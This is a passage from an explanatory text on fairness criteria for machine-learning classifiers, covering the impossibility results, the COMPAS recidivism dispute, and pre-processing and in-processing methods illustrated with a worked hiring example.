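Demographic parity requires that jobs go to each group in proportion to its applicants, regardless of their recorded qualifications. The hiring model fails this test, with selection rates of 50% and 28%. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity. First, an employer can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which may happen without malice if the employer has few records of the second group. Second, it rules out a perfect model when the groups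 have different proportions of qualified applicants. In this example, an employer that selected all 800 qualified applicants and nobody else would have selection rates of 50% and 30%.

Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalized odds instead:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

The formula equalises true positive rates when y = 1 (80% and 70% in the hiring example) and false positive rates when y = 0 (20% and 10%). The moral claim is that people who are alike in the outcome that matters should have the same chance of each decision. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) defines unfairness as a difference between groups in this kind of error rate and calls it "disparate mistreatment", so a model that satisfies equalized odds avoids it.

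Equal opportunity requires the formula to hold only for y = 1. Applicants who would do the job well must have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to, but the criterion doesn't constrain how the model treats unqualified applicants.

Equal precision, which many researchers call predictive parity, reverses the order of the condition. It starts from the decision and looks at the outcome:

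P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

The argument for equalising precision is that selected candidates should be equally likely to be suitable whichever group they come from, so that a manager has no reason to expect less of a recruit from group B. The hiring model has a precision of 80% in group A and 75% in group B.

Calibration makes a similar demand of the scores:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

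If 60% of the people with a certain score are qualified in one group and 40% in the other, whoever uses the score has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) give this as the reason for wanting calibration. They ask for a stricter version in which, for example, 60% of the people who receive a score of 0.6 have the outcome.

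The hiring table shows decisions but not scores, so we assume the following scores. In group A, the model gave 0.8 to the 500 people it selected and 0.2 to the 500 it rejected. In group B, it gave 0.75 to the 280 it selected and 0.125 to the 720 it rejected. In both groups, the share of people at each score who are qualified equals the score, so the model is calibrated even in the strict sense. Its precision still differs between the groups because the people it selected in group A have higher scores than those it selected in group B.

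### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single identity links the base rate to precision and the error rates. Let p be a group's base rate and n its size. The model correctly selects (true positive rate) × p × n qualified people. Precision fixes how many unqualified people come with them, since for each true positive there are (1 − precision)/precision false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p) × n unqualified people in the group gives

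false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

For group B, this is (0.3/0.7) × (0.25/0.75) × 0.7, or 10%, as in the table.

Now suppose that a better model had a precision of 80% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. Its false positive rate would have to be 20% in group A and 8.6% in group B. In group B, the model would select 240 of the 300 qualified applicants. At 80% precision, it would also select 60 of the 700 unqualified applicants, or 8.6%. No training method can change this, because the base rate, precision and true positive rate together determine the false positive rate.

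The developer can only decide which quantity will differ. The table gives some of the possibilities, with group A's figure first and group B's second. The last row is based on the scores assumed above, with any leftover places going to people chosen at random from those with equal scores.

| What the employer equalises | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
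| Nothing (the present model) | 50%, 28% | 80%, 70% | 20%, 10% | 80%, 75% |
| Precision and true positive rate | 50%, 30% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 8.6% | 80%, 80% |
| True and false positive rates | 50%, 38% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 63% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 21%, 30% | 34%, 80% | 8.6%, 8.6% | 80%, 80% |
| Selection rate | 39%, 39% | 62%, 75% | 16%, 24% | 80%, 57% |

The fourth row is the oddest because the employer has to turn away two-thirds of the qualified people in group A to keep precision and false positive rates equal. The employer can't raise group B's false positive rate to 20% instead, because 80% precision would then require hiring 560 qualified people from a group that has 300.

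Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no decisions, and Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a similar result for scores. They combined strict calibration with two conditions that generalise equal error rates. Qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. The scores assumed in the hiring example fail both conditions. Qualified applicants average 0.68 in group A and 0.56 in group B, and unqualified applicants average 0.32 and 0.19, respectively.

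A short calculation shows why no other scores would do better. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people, the same in both groups. Then

0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5 for group A, and 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3 for group B

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means that the model predicts perfectly who is qualified. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and other solutions would exist. Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the theorem's only exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of these exceptions. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign.

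### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, which gives criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Being selected is a disadvantage here, so a false positive harms the defendant, whom a court may detain unnecessarily.

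| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (arrested again within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to get a high score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that error rates were the wrong test and that its scores had roughly equal precision for both groups. Other researchers defended the scores as calibrated. For example, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 61% of Black and 60% of White defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

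The identity explains much of the disagreement. If COMPAS had given Black defendants the same precision and true positive rate as White defendants, their false positive rate would still have been 38%, against 23% for White defendants. So about 15 points of the 21-point gap were unavoidable for a program with equal precision and true positive rates, given these base rates. Chouldechova calculated that to equalise the false positive rates as well as precision, COMPAS would have had to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

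ProPublica's error rates therefore don't prove that the program held Black defendants to a harsher standard. They do measure a burden, as Chouldechova showed with a simple sentencing rule that gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty differs between the groups by

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

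If the maximum sentence is a year longer than the minimum, Black defendants who never reoffend serve about 2.6 months more on average than White defendants who never reoffend. Among those who do reoffend, the difference is about 2.4 months. Equal precision does not prevent these differences. The gap in false positives persisted among defendants with few previous offences, and it shrank but did not disappear when Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

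*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects precision but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main figures still hold. A deeper problem is that the label records arrests, not offences. US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If they catch offenders from one group more often, every figure in the table is unreliable.

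A score can also be calibrated by race but not by sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 in Broward County reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge who detained everyone with that score would be stricter with women than with men of equal risk. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate risk tools for men and women.

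### The objection from risk distributions

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their co-authors think that both sides of the COMPAS dispute were measuring the wrong thing. Each person has some probability of the outcome given what is known about them, and a group's risk distribution is how these probabilities are spread among its members. Together with the decision threshold, this distribution determines the group's selection rate, error rates and precision. Risk distributions generally differ between groups, so these figures will too, even if everyone faces the same threshold and every probability is correct.

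An auditor who has only the counts and error rates from the hiring example can't tell whether the employer applied the same standard to both groups. With the scores supposed above, an employer that selects everyone who scores over 0.5 does apply the same standard, and its true positive rate is 80% in one group and 70% in the other. Suppose instead that 120 of the 720 rejected applicants in group B scored 0.6 and the other 600 scored 0.03, and that the employer required 0.7 from group B but only 0.5 from group A. The counts in the table would be identical, but the employer would be rejecting 120 people whom it would have accepted from group A.

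Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination of this kind happens at the threshold, but error rates and precision also average over people far from it. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, point out that minority and White borrowers may repay at different rates even if a bank has treated them alike. They devised a test that estimates the thresholds and the risk distributions together, and on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina they found that comparing success rates alone could mislead. The objection therefore applies to both Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's accusation. Equal base rates would not remove it, because two groups with the same average risk can have different numbers of people above a threshold.

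The second part of the objection is that equalising error rates does harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that if every unnecessary detention is equally harmful and every violent crime is equally bad, the best rule is a single risk threshold for everyone. The best rule that also satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates generally needs a different threshold for each group. They estimated the effects of these constraints using data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, comparing rules that each detained 30% of them. The single threshold detained 40% of Black and 18% of White defendants, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%. Equalising the false positive rates raised violent crime by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. For demographic parity the figures were 9% and 17%.

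Some of that harm may fall on the group the constraint is meant to protect. Suppose a society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a risk threshold of 25%. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that equalising false positive rates in Broward County would lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants, which is too strict, and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. The higher threshold would be more lenient on Black defendants, but people in Black neighbourhoods would suffer more crime if most victims live near the offender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also reports cases in which constraints intended to improve fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

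A false positive rate can fall without helping anyone. Suppose 45 of 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend are detained. The police then begin arresting people for minor drug offences, and courts release 50 more low-risk Black defendants who would not reoffend. The rate drops from 45% to 30%, although the same 45 people are in jail. A developer can also lower the rate by discarding information. Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised false positive rates in the Broward data by making the scores of Black defendants less accurate. The chance that a reoffender had a higher score than a non-reoffender fell from 76% to 57%, where 50% is a coin toss, so the Black defendants detained were no longer the riskiest ones.

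### Replies to the objection

Hardt and his co-authors defended equal error rates as a way of moving the burden of uncertainty from applicants to the organisation making the decision. In the hiring example, equal opportunity at 80% requires the employer to accept 30 more qualified people from group B. The rejected applicants all score 0.125, so it would have to accept 240 of them to get those 30. A skills test that identified the qualified ones would spare it up to 210 poor hires, so the constraint gives it a reason to pay for such a test.

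The incentive is less reliable than Hardt and colleagues suggest. The employer could also reach equality by lowering group A's true positive rate to 70%, which means turning away about 63 people, 50 of them qualified. This may cost less than the test or the poor hires, but it helps nobody in group B. Better information doesn't necessarily equalise false positive rates either. In Broward County, the scores ranked Black defendants slightly more accurately than White defendants, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

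A more damaging objection to a single threshold is that it assumes the estimated risks are right, and a model trained on arrests will overstate the risk of anyone whom the police watch more closely. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and say there is no easy solution, but they suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which are thought to be less distorted. In Broward County, the police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of White defendants for violent offences, which Corbett-Davies and Goel take as a sign of a real difference in risk. Equalising error rates instead wouldn't correct faulty labels, because the error rates are calculated from the same labels.

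They also concede that the same error may do more harm in one group than in another. If detaining a Black defendant does more social damage than detaining a White one, the best thresholds differ. A lender might likewise use different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. The argument that equal error rates harm both groups also assumes that a decision's harms and benefits fall largely within the group. This is plausible for some violent crime but not for hiring, where a poor hire harms the employer and a mistaken rejection harms the applicant.

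The objection is right that a gap in error rates can't by itself establish discrimination, though it should start an investigation into thresholds, labels and features. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the gap, because the people given extra months in Chouldechova's sentencing example did nothing to deserve them, and they serve those months even if the risk distribution is correct.

Calibration needs equal caution, as Corbett-Davies and his colleagues themselves warn. Suppose that 20% of Black and 20% of White defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. A malicious developer uses criminal records to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores White defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. A bank could discriminate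 against loan applicants in the same way by scoring them on postcode alone. An auditor who finds that scores are calibrated therefore still has to check what information the developer left out.

### Changing what the decision is worth

Both impossibility results take the base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, published in April, let them change. In their model people know how an institution will classify them and choose whether to comply with a rule, such as paying their taxes. Compliance costs each person some amount c. A favourable decision is worth r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes of classification. A person complies if

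c ≤ r × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The institution first equalises the error rates by adding randomness to its decisions. It then adjusts r separately for each group until both groups comply equally often, which makes their base rates equal. Chouldechova's identity then implies that precision is equal too.

In one example, compliance costs average 0 in group X and 1 in group Y, with the same spread. Without an incentive, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. If the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 20%, raising Y's stakes to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, brings its compliance to 50% while X's stakes remain at zero. This moves the conflict from the decisions to their consequences, because the same favourable decision is now worth more to members of Y than to members of X.

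When one group faces higher costs throughout, as here, equal compliance requires unequal stakes. When the groups' costs overlap differently, equal stakes can sometimes produce equal compliance. In a second example, costs vary more widely in X than in Y, and strong equal incentives bring both groups to 84% compliance. In a third, the only equal stakes that equalise compliance are negative, so the institution would have to reward people for breaking the rule.

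The escape works only if people can change the behaviour that the institution is judging and the institution is free to set the stakes. Penn and Patty say their model suits tax compliance or eligibility for benefits but not past crimes or medical diagnoses. It would have done little for the defendants in Broward County, whose criminal records already existed. It doesn't help the employer with its 2,000 current applicants either, though better rewards might encourage future ones to train. Offering those rewards to only one race or sex would itself be a difference in treatment.

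### How to choose

A developer can begin by asking who each kind of error harms. In hiring, a false negative denies a capable applicant a job, which makes equal opportunity a natural choice. In bail decisions, a false positive jails a harmless person, so the false positive rate matters most to defendants, while false negatives harm future victims. A loan that the borrower can't repay hurts both the borrower and the bank, so a lender has reason to look at both error rates. A hospital that rations extra care needs each score to correspond to the same level of illness in every group. The health-care model described earlier was roughly calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness.

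The developer then has to ask whether the labels are reliable, since every criterion except demographic parity depends on them. Suppose managers have recorded only 240 of group B's 300 capable people as qualified. A model that selects 80% of those 240, and 10% of the 60 whom the managers overlooked, has a recorded true positive rate of 80% but a real rate of 66%. If better labels are unavailable, demographic parity at least doesn't build the managers' mistakes into the target. Whoever chooses it then has to defend either the assumption that the groups are equally capable or the decision to offset a difference between them.

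Missing labels limit the choice too. Without outcomes for rejected applicants, an employer can calculate precision but can only estimate the error rates.

Legal requirements narrow the choice further. None of the group criteria corresponds to disparate treatment or direct discrimination, which depend on why a particular person was turned down. The criteria correspond more closely to disparate impact, but not completely.

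| Criterion | Nearest legal concept | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The unequal effect that a claimant must show in a US disparate impact or UK or EU indirect discrimination claim | The employer may justify a gap, and the four-fifths rule tolerates a ratio as low as 0.8 |
| Equal opportunity and equalized odds | The US question of how much of the gap the model itself causes | A model can satisfy both and still fail the four-fifths rule |
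| Equal precision | The US defence that a practice is job related | The employer must show that selection predicts performance, not that it does so equally well in each group |
| Calibration | The same defence | A calibrated model can leave out information that would help one group |

The current US dispute matters most to a developer in the case shown in the second row. Equalized odds would remove the 10 points of the selection gap that come from treating equally qualified people differently, but a court might still ask the employer to justify the 12 points that come from different base rates.

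For the employer in the hiring example, equal opportunity is the most defensible target if its performance records are sound. The employer should also report precision and selection rates, and check results for smaller groups, such as older women, which the averages can hide. It could still face legal challenges after meeting the target. The improved model in the second row of the earlier table has a true positive rate and precision of 80% in both groups, but it selects 30% of group B and 50% of group A. Because the ratio of these selection rates is only 0.6, the employer would still need evidence that its scores predict performance.

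## Correcting the data before training

A developer who has chosen a fairness criterion can begin by changing the training data, which researchers call pre-processing. This makes most sense when the labels or the sample are flawed, because any model trained on that data will reproduce the flaws. It may also be the only option when the developer can't alter the training software. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found pre-processing in 37.9% of the public software projects it examined.

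*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes three situations that call for a correction. In the first, past employers favoured white men for senior jobs. In the second, several people labelled the records by different standards, so patients in one city seem more anxious only because their interviewer diagnosed anxiety more readily. In the third, group membership helps predict something missing from the data. A bank can't observe whether a borrower's family would help with a mortgage, and if such help is more common in some ethnic groups, ethnicity improves its predictions. Correcting the data could remove labelling errors in the first two situations, but the bank's labels are right, so the same correction could introduce errors there.

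### A better target or more data

If the model predicts the wrong thing, as the health-care model did with cost, the developer should change the target first. If the target is sound but the model predicts one group badly, more data may be enough. Chen and colleagues, whose diagnostic method compares the value of more records with that of more features, split each group's error rate into three parts:

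error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that no model could avoid with the available features, so reducing it requires more features. Bias, in this statistical sense, comes from a model too rigid to fit the group, and a more flexible model reduces it. Variance comes from which records the developer happened to collect, and collecting more records reduces it.

To predict what more records would achieve, the researchers trained models on samples of increasing size n and fitted the curve

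error = αn^(−β) + δ

to each group. Suppose that both groups follow 2/√n + 0.10, and the employer has 10,000 records from group A and 400 from group B. The error rates are 12% and 20%. With 1,600 records, group B's rate would fall to 15%, and with 10,000 it would match group A's. But if group B's δ were 0.16, no number of records would bring its error rate below 16%, and the employer would need better features or a different model.

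Chen and colleagues trained models on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. They estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. They also looked for the groups with the widest gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men, compared with 54% of the women and 46% of the men in other occupations. They suggested that finer job categories might help. Their analysis does not cover incorrect labels.

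### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more in training. Each case gets the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have that combination if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually have it. Suppose the employer in the hiring example has learned which of the 2,000 applicants were truly qualified and trains its next model on their records. Half of the applicants are in group A and 40% of all applicants are qualified, so qualified members of group A would make up 20% of the records if group and qualification were unrelated. They actually make up 25%, so their weight is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8.

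| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group A | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| Unqualified, group A | 500 | 1.2 | 600 |
| Qualified, group B | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| Unqualified, group B | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 40%. During training, a mistake about a qualified applicant from group B counts 1.33 times as much as it did before.

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on such methods, points out that the training procedure has to accept weights. If it doesn't, the developer can duplicate some records and drop others until the four sets reach the sizes in the last column. Kamiran and Calders tried choosing these records at random and also choosing the ones closest to the border between the two labels, because they thought discrimination was most likely to have affected those.

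Reweighing works well when a feature is related to the label only through the group. In the earlier example, group A is men, group B is women, and 50 men and 400 women report a career break. Suppose breaks are equally common among qualified and unqualified people of the same sex. In the original records, 32% of people with a break are qualified, compared with 42% of those without, so a model trained without sex as a feature learns to penalise breaks. After reweighing, the figure is 40% for both, so the data no longer give the model a basis for that penalty.

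Equal weighted labels do not guarantee equal decisions, however. Suppose the model also has the result of a skills test, which 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants pass in both groups. People who pass are 86% likely to be qualified, with or without the weights. An employer that selects everyone who passes will therefore take 50% of group A and 34% of group B, the same shares as without reweighing. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) identifies the assumption that fails here. Kamiran and Calders expected predictions close to the labels to be independent of the group, because the weighted labels are. A developer can't see the failure in the weighted data, but can detect it by comparing selection rates on unaltered records that the model hasn't seen.

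*Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naive Bayes* (2022) notes that the training procedure can also introduce a disparity, which changing the data may not remove. Kamiran and Calders found that results depended heavily on the type of model. On census data, a decision tree (a model that sorts people through a series of questions) predicted high incomes for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. Deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.7 points. Resampling the borderline cases cut it to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. Models that change a lot when their training data changes slightly, as decision trees do, responded best.

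### Relabelling

If past managers marked capable women as unqualified, reweighing leaves those labels in place. Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, changes them. The developer first trains a model on the existing labels to rank everyone. In the disadvantaged group, the highest-ranked people with an unfavourable label get a favourable one, and in the other group an equal number of the lowest-ranked people with a favourable label lose it. The number of changes needed in each group is

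M = (difference in base rates) × (size of A) × (size of B) / (total)

With the true labels of the hiring example, M is 0.2 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000, or 100. The developer would mark 100 unqualified members of group B as qualified and 100 qualified members of group A as unqualified. Both base rates would become 40%, but 200 correct labels would become wrong. A model that reproduced the new labels perfectly would select 400 people from each group. It would reject 100 qualified people from group A, and a quarter of those it selected from group B would be unqualified.

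The method does better when the labels really are biased, but it still introduces many errors. Take the earlier case in which managers recorded only 240 of group B's 300 capable people as qualified, and suppose they made no mistakes about group A. The base rates in the records are 50% and 24%, so M is 130. At best, 60 of the 130 promotions correct a mistake. The other 70 promotions and all 130 demotions are new errors, because the method closes the whole gap without distinguishing the part caused by the managers' mistakes. The method may also fail to correct the labels of women with career breaks, because they will rank low if the ranking comes from a model that has learned to penalise such breaks.

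The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) lists 123 publications on changing training data. It describes an alternative that changes people's labels to match those of others with similar features. The method addresses inconsistent treatment instead of a gap in averages, so it's closer to the idea of disparate treatment. As with individual fairness, someone has to decide who is similar.

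Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that their methods also remove differences that have an acceptable explanation. If men have had more car accidents than women, an insurer that refuses more men because of their accident records is not necessarily discriminating by sex. To find out whether a correction has erased a true difference, the developer needs a measure of the outcome that doesn't come from the disputed labels, such as a work sample. If people with the same score did equally well on this measure in both groups before the correction but not after it, the correction has gone too far.

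### Repairing the features

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, leave the labels alone and change the features. For each feature, they find a person's rank within their own group and replace the value with the one at the same rank in a common distribution, midway between the groups' own:

repaired value = F⁻¹(F_g(x))

F_g(x) is the share of group g with values up to x, and F⁻¹ converts that share into a value on the common distribution. In an invented example, women average 550 on a test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. A developer can preserve more information by moving each value only part of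 the way to its corrected value.

The repair has to apply to new applicants as well as to the training data, so an employer must know each applicant's group and adjust their marks for it. Doing so may itself be disparate treatment, and reweighing doesn't require it.

To see whether repair is needed, Feldman and colleagues use the usual test for proxies, predicting the group from the other features. They measure success by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the two groups' error rates and is 50% for pure guessing. Selection decisions can themselves serve as a guess. If someone guesses that everyone selected in the hiring example is from group A and everyone rejected is from group B, they are wrong about 50% of group A and 28% of group B, a balanced error rate of 39%. In general, a model that selects a share q of group B and fails the four-fifths rule must select more than 1.25q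 of group A. The same guess then has a balanced error rate below

(1 − 1.25q + q)/2 = 1/2 − q/8

For q = 28%, this is 46.5%. If nobody can predict the group from the features with an error rate below 46.5%, every model that uses only those features and selects at least 28% of group B passes the rule.

It is hard to establish that nobody can predict a person's group from the features, because a simple predictor can miss a proxy made up of several features. Repairing features one at a time can leave such a proxy in place. Suppose half of each group does well in a written test and half does well in an interview. In group A the same people do well in both, while in group B those who do well in one do badly in the other. Each mark already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing, but the two marks together identify every applicant's group. The developer can detect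 this by repeating the proxy test on the repaired features with a model flexible enough to combine them.

The amount of accuracy lost to repair varies widely between datasets. On census data, full repair lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label) from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Some partial repairs overshot and favoured the group they were meant to protect. The method also handles only features with a natural order, so the researchers had to drop categories such as occupation.

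### Representations that hide the group

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace all the features at once. Their program creates a small set of prototypes, or typical profiles, and describes each person only by the probabilities with which it assigns them to each prototype. It chooses the prototypes to minimise

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

L_z measures how far the two groups differ in their average probability for each prototype. L_x is the error in reconstructing people's original features from the prototypes, L_y is the error in predicting the label, and the A's are the weights on the three terms. The researchers imagined an impartial body creating the representation and passing it to companies, which could then train whatever models they liked.

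If the groups have equal average probabilities of belonging to each prototype, and the final score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, the groups' average scores must be equal, but their selection rates can differ. Suppose there are two prototypes, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Everyone in group A has a probability of one-third for the first prototype, so they all score 0.4. In group B, a third of people belong entirely to the first prototype and the rest to the second. Group B's average is also 0.4, but a threshold of 0.5 selects a third of group B and nobody from group A. A company could also recover each applicant's group from this representation, since only members of group A have a probability of one-third for the first prototype.

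Zemel and colleagues checked for such leaks with a linear predictor, which would not detect the one in this example. It predicted the group much less accurately from their representations than from the original features, though they cautioned that the result was "specific to the method of predicting S", where S is the protected attribute. Later developers have used adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to recover the group while the first is trained to prevent it. Zemel and colleagues also acknowledged that eliminating every difference is a problem when the groups truly differ in the outcome.

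### Recent tests and synthetic data

Newer evaluations favour the simplest of these methods. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) compared four of them on standard datasets. In the census data, one group had favourable labels at 0.36 times the other's rate. Reweighing raises this ratio to 1 by construction, so the paper's test of a trained model is more informative. A logistic regression trained on the weighted records had smaller gaps between the groups at most thresholds and similar balanced accuracy, but the gap in error rates still varied with the threshold.

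Learned representations did badly. They labelled all 1,000 people in the German credit data as good risks, which made the groups perfectly equal but left the data useless for training. In the COMPAS data, they cut the share of favourable labels from 53% to 3%. Feature repair doesn't alter labels, so it left the ratio of favourable labels unchanged. Oldfield and colleagues took this as a sign of weakness, but their comparison couldn't have revealed any benefit from the method.

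*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) provides better evidence against feature repair, as it measured the decisions of trained models. It used four datasets and repeated each experiment 20 times, training models on real records and on synthetic ones. A program generated the synthetic records to resemble real people, adding noise to limit what they could reveal about any individual. On the synthetic records, feature repair made almost no difference, perhaps because the way the data was prepared did not suit it. Learned representations nearly equalised the groups but lost a lot of accuracy, and occasionally left only one label in the COMPAS data, so that training failed.

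Reweighing was the most stable of the three methods. It mainly narrowed gaps in selection rates and had little effect on gaps in true positive rates, so it is a weak tool for an employer that has chosen equal opportunity. Adjusting decisions after training generally gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy.

Developers can also correct a dataset by adding synthetic records where real ones are scarce. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (November 2026) examines this method for equal opportunity, with the amount of synthetic data set separately for each combination of group and label. According to the paper, differences between synthetic and real records can introduce new bias, and the best mixture is not necessarily an exactly balanced one.

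In the hiring example, the employer would have to add 400 synthetic qualified women, all modelled on the 300 real ones, to raise group B's base rate to 50%. Of those 300, 120 (40%) have had a career break, the same share as among unqualified women. If the program generates only women without breaks, the share among qualified women falls to 120 of 700, or 17%, and the next model will learn to associate career breaks with being unqualified. The developer can catch this by comparing the synthetic women with the real ones before training, and by testing the model only on real applicants.

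## Putting fairness constraints into training

Correcting the data doesn't control the decisions of the model that a developer then trains on it. In the skills-test example, the employer gave both groups the same weighted base rate and still selected 50% of one and 34% of the other. A developer who can change the training procedure can limit the disparity directly, which researchers call in-processing. The task is a constrained optimisation problem. Among all the models that the procedure could produce, the developer wants the one with

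the lowest error, subject to |selection rate of A − selection rate of B| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. For equal opportunity, true positive rates replace selection rates.

The limit is hard to impose because most training procedures rely on a smooth measure of error, called the loss. They calculate how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, adjust the weights to reduce it, and repeat this thousands of times. A selection rate provides no direction for these adjustments because almost any tiny change in the weights leaves it unchanged. If the threshold is 0.5, raising an applicant's score from 0.45 to 0.46 doesn't affect the rate. When the score crosses 0.5, the rate for a group of 1,000 people jumps by 0.1 percentage points.

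Step functions are hard to optimize in practice. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) describes a program that sorts people into clusters while trying to keep each cluster balanced between groups. Versions that put each person wholly in one cluster often failed to reduce the imbalance, while a version that let people belong partly to several clusters brought it close to zero. The main methods for training classifiers each avoid step functions in a different way.

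### The covariance constraint

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replaced the yes-or-no decision with the applicant's distance from the decision boundary, the line where the model switches from rejection to selection. In logistic regression this distance is the weighted sum of features, which is 0 at a score of 0.5, positive above it and negative below. The constraint is

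−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ ≤ c

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to group A and 0 if they belong to group B, z̄ is the average of z, dᵢ is the person's distance from the boundary, and c is the bound. The expression in the middle is the covariance between group membership and distance.

With two equal groups, zᵢ − z̄ is 0.5 for everyone in A and −0.5 for everyone in B, so the covariance is a quarter of the difference between the groups' average distances. In the hiring example, we assumed that half of group A scores 0.8 (a distance of 1.39) and half scores 0.2 (−1.39), for an average distance of 0. In group B, 28% of people score 0.75 (1.10) and 72% score 0.125 (−1.95), for an average of −1.09. The covariance is about 0.27. Setting c to 0.1 would force the two averages to within 0.4 of each other.

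Distance changes smoothly with the weights, and for logistic regression the whole problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The model needs the protected attribute only for training, not for making decisions.

Zafar and colleagues tested the method on census records of 45,222 people and on 41,188 customers of a bank. As they tightened the bound, the ratio of the two groups' selection rates rose towards 1, often with a small loss of accuracy. They could not derive the ratio that a given bound c would produce, so a developer has to try several values. The method was also less effective for a racial category that made up 0.8% of the census records, because the group was too small to give a good estimate of the covariance.

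On the bank data, the models closed the gap entirely by withdrawing favourable decisions from the better-placed group, and nobody in the other group gained one. This happened because it reduced accuracy the least and the constraint allowed it. The researchers therefore proposed a second version, designed with the business necessity defence in mind, that minimises the covariance subject to a limit on the extra loss. The developer can also set the limit person by person, so that everyone the original model selected is still selected. This protection made the models less accurate at the same ratio of selection rates.

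### Putting a price on disparity

Instead of capping the disparity, a developer can charge for it. Let m be a multiplier that sets the price, and let the training procedure minimise

error + m × (selection rate of A − selection rate of B)

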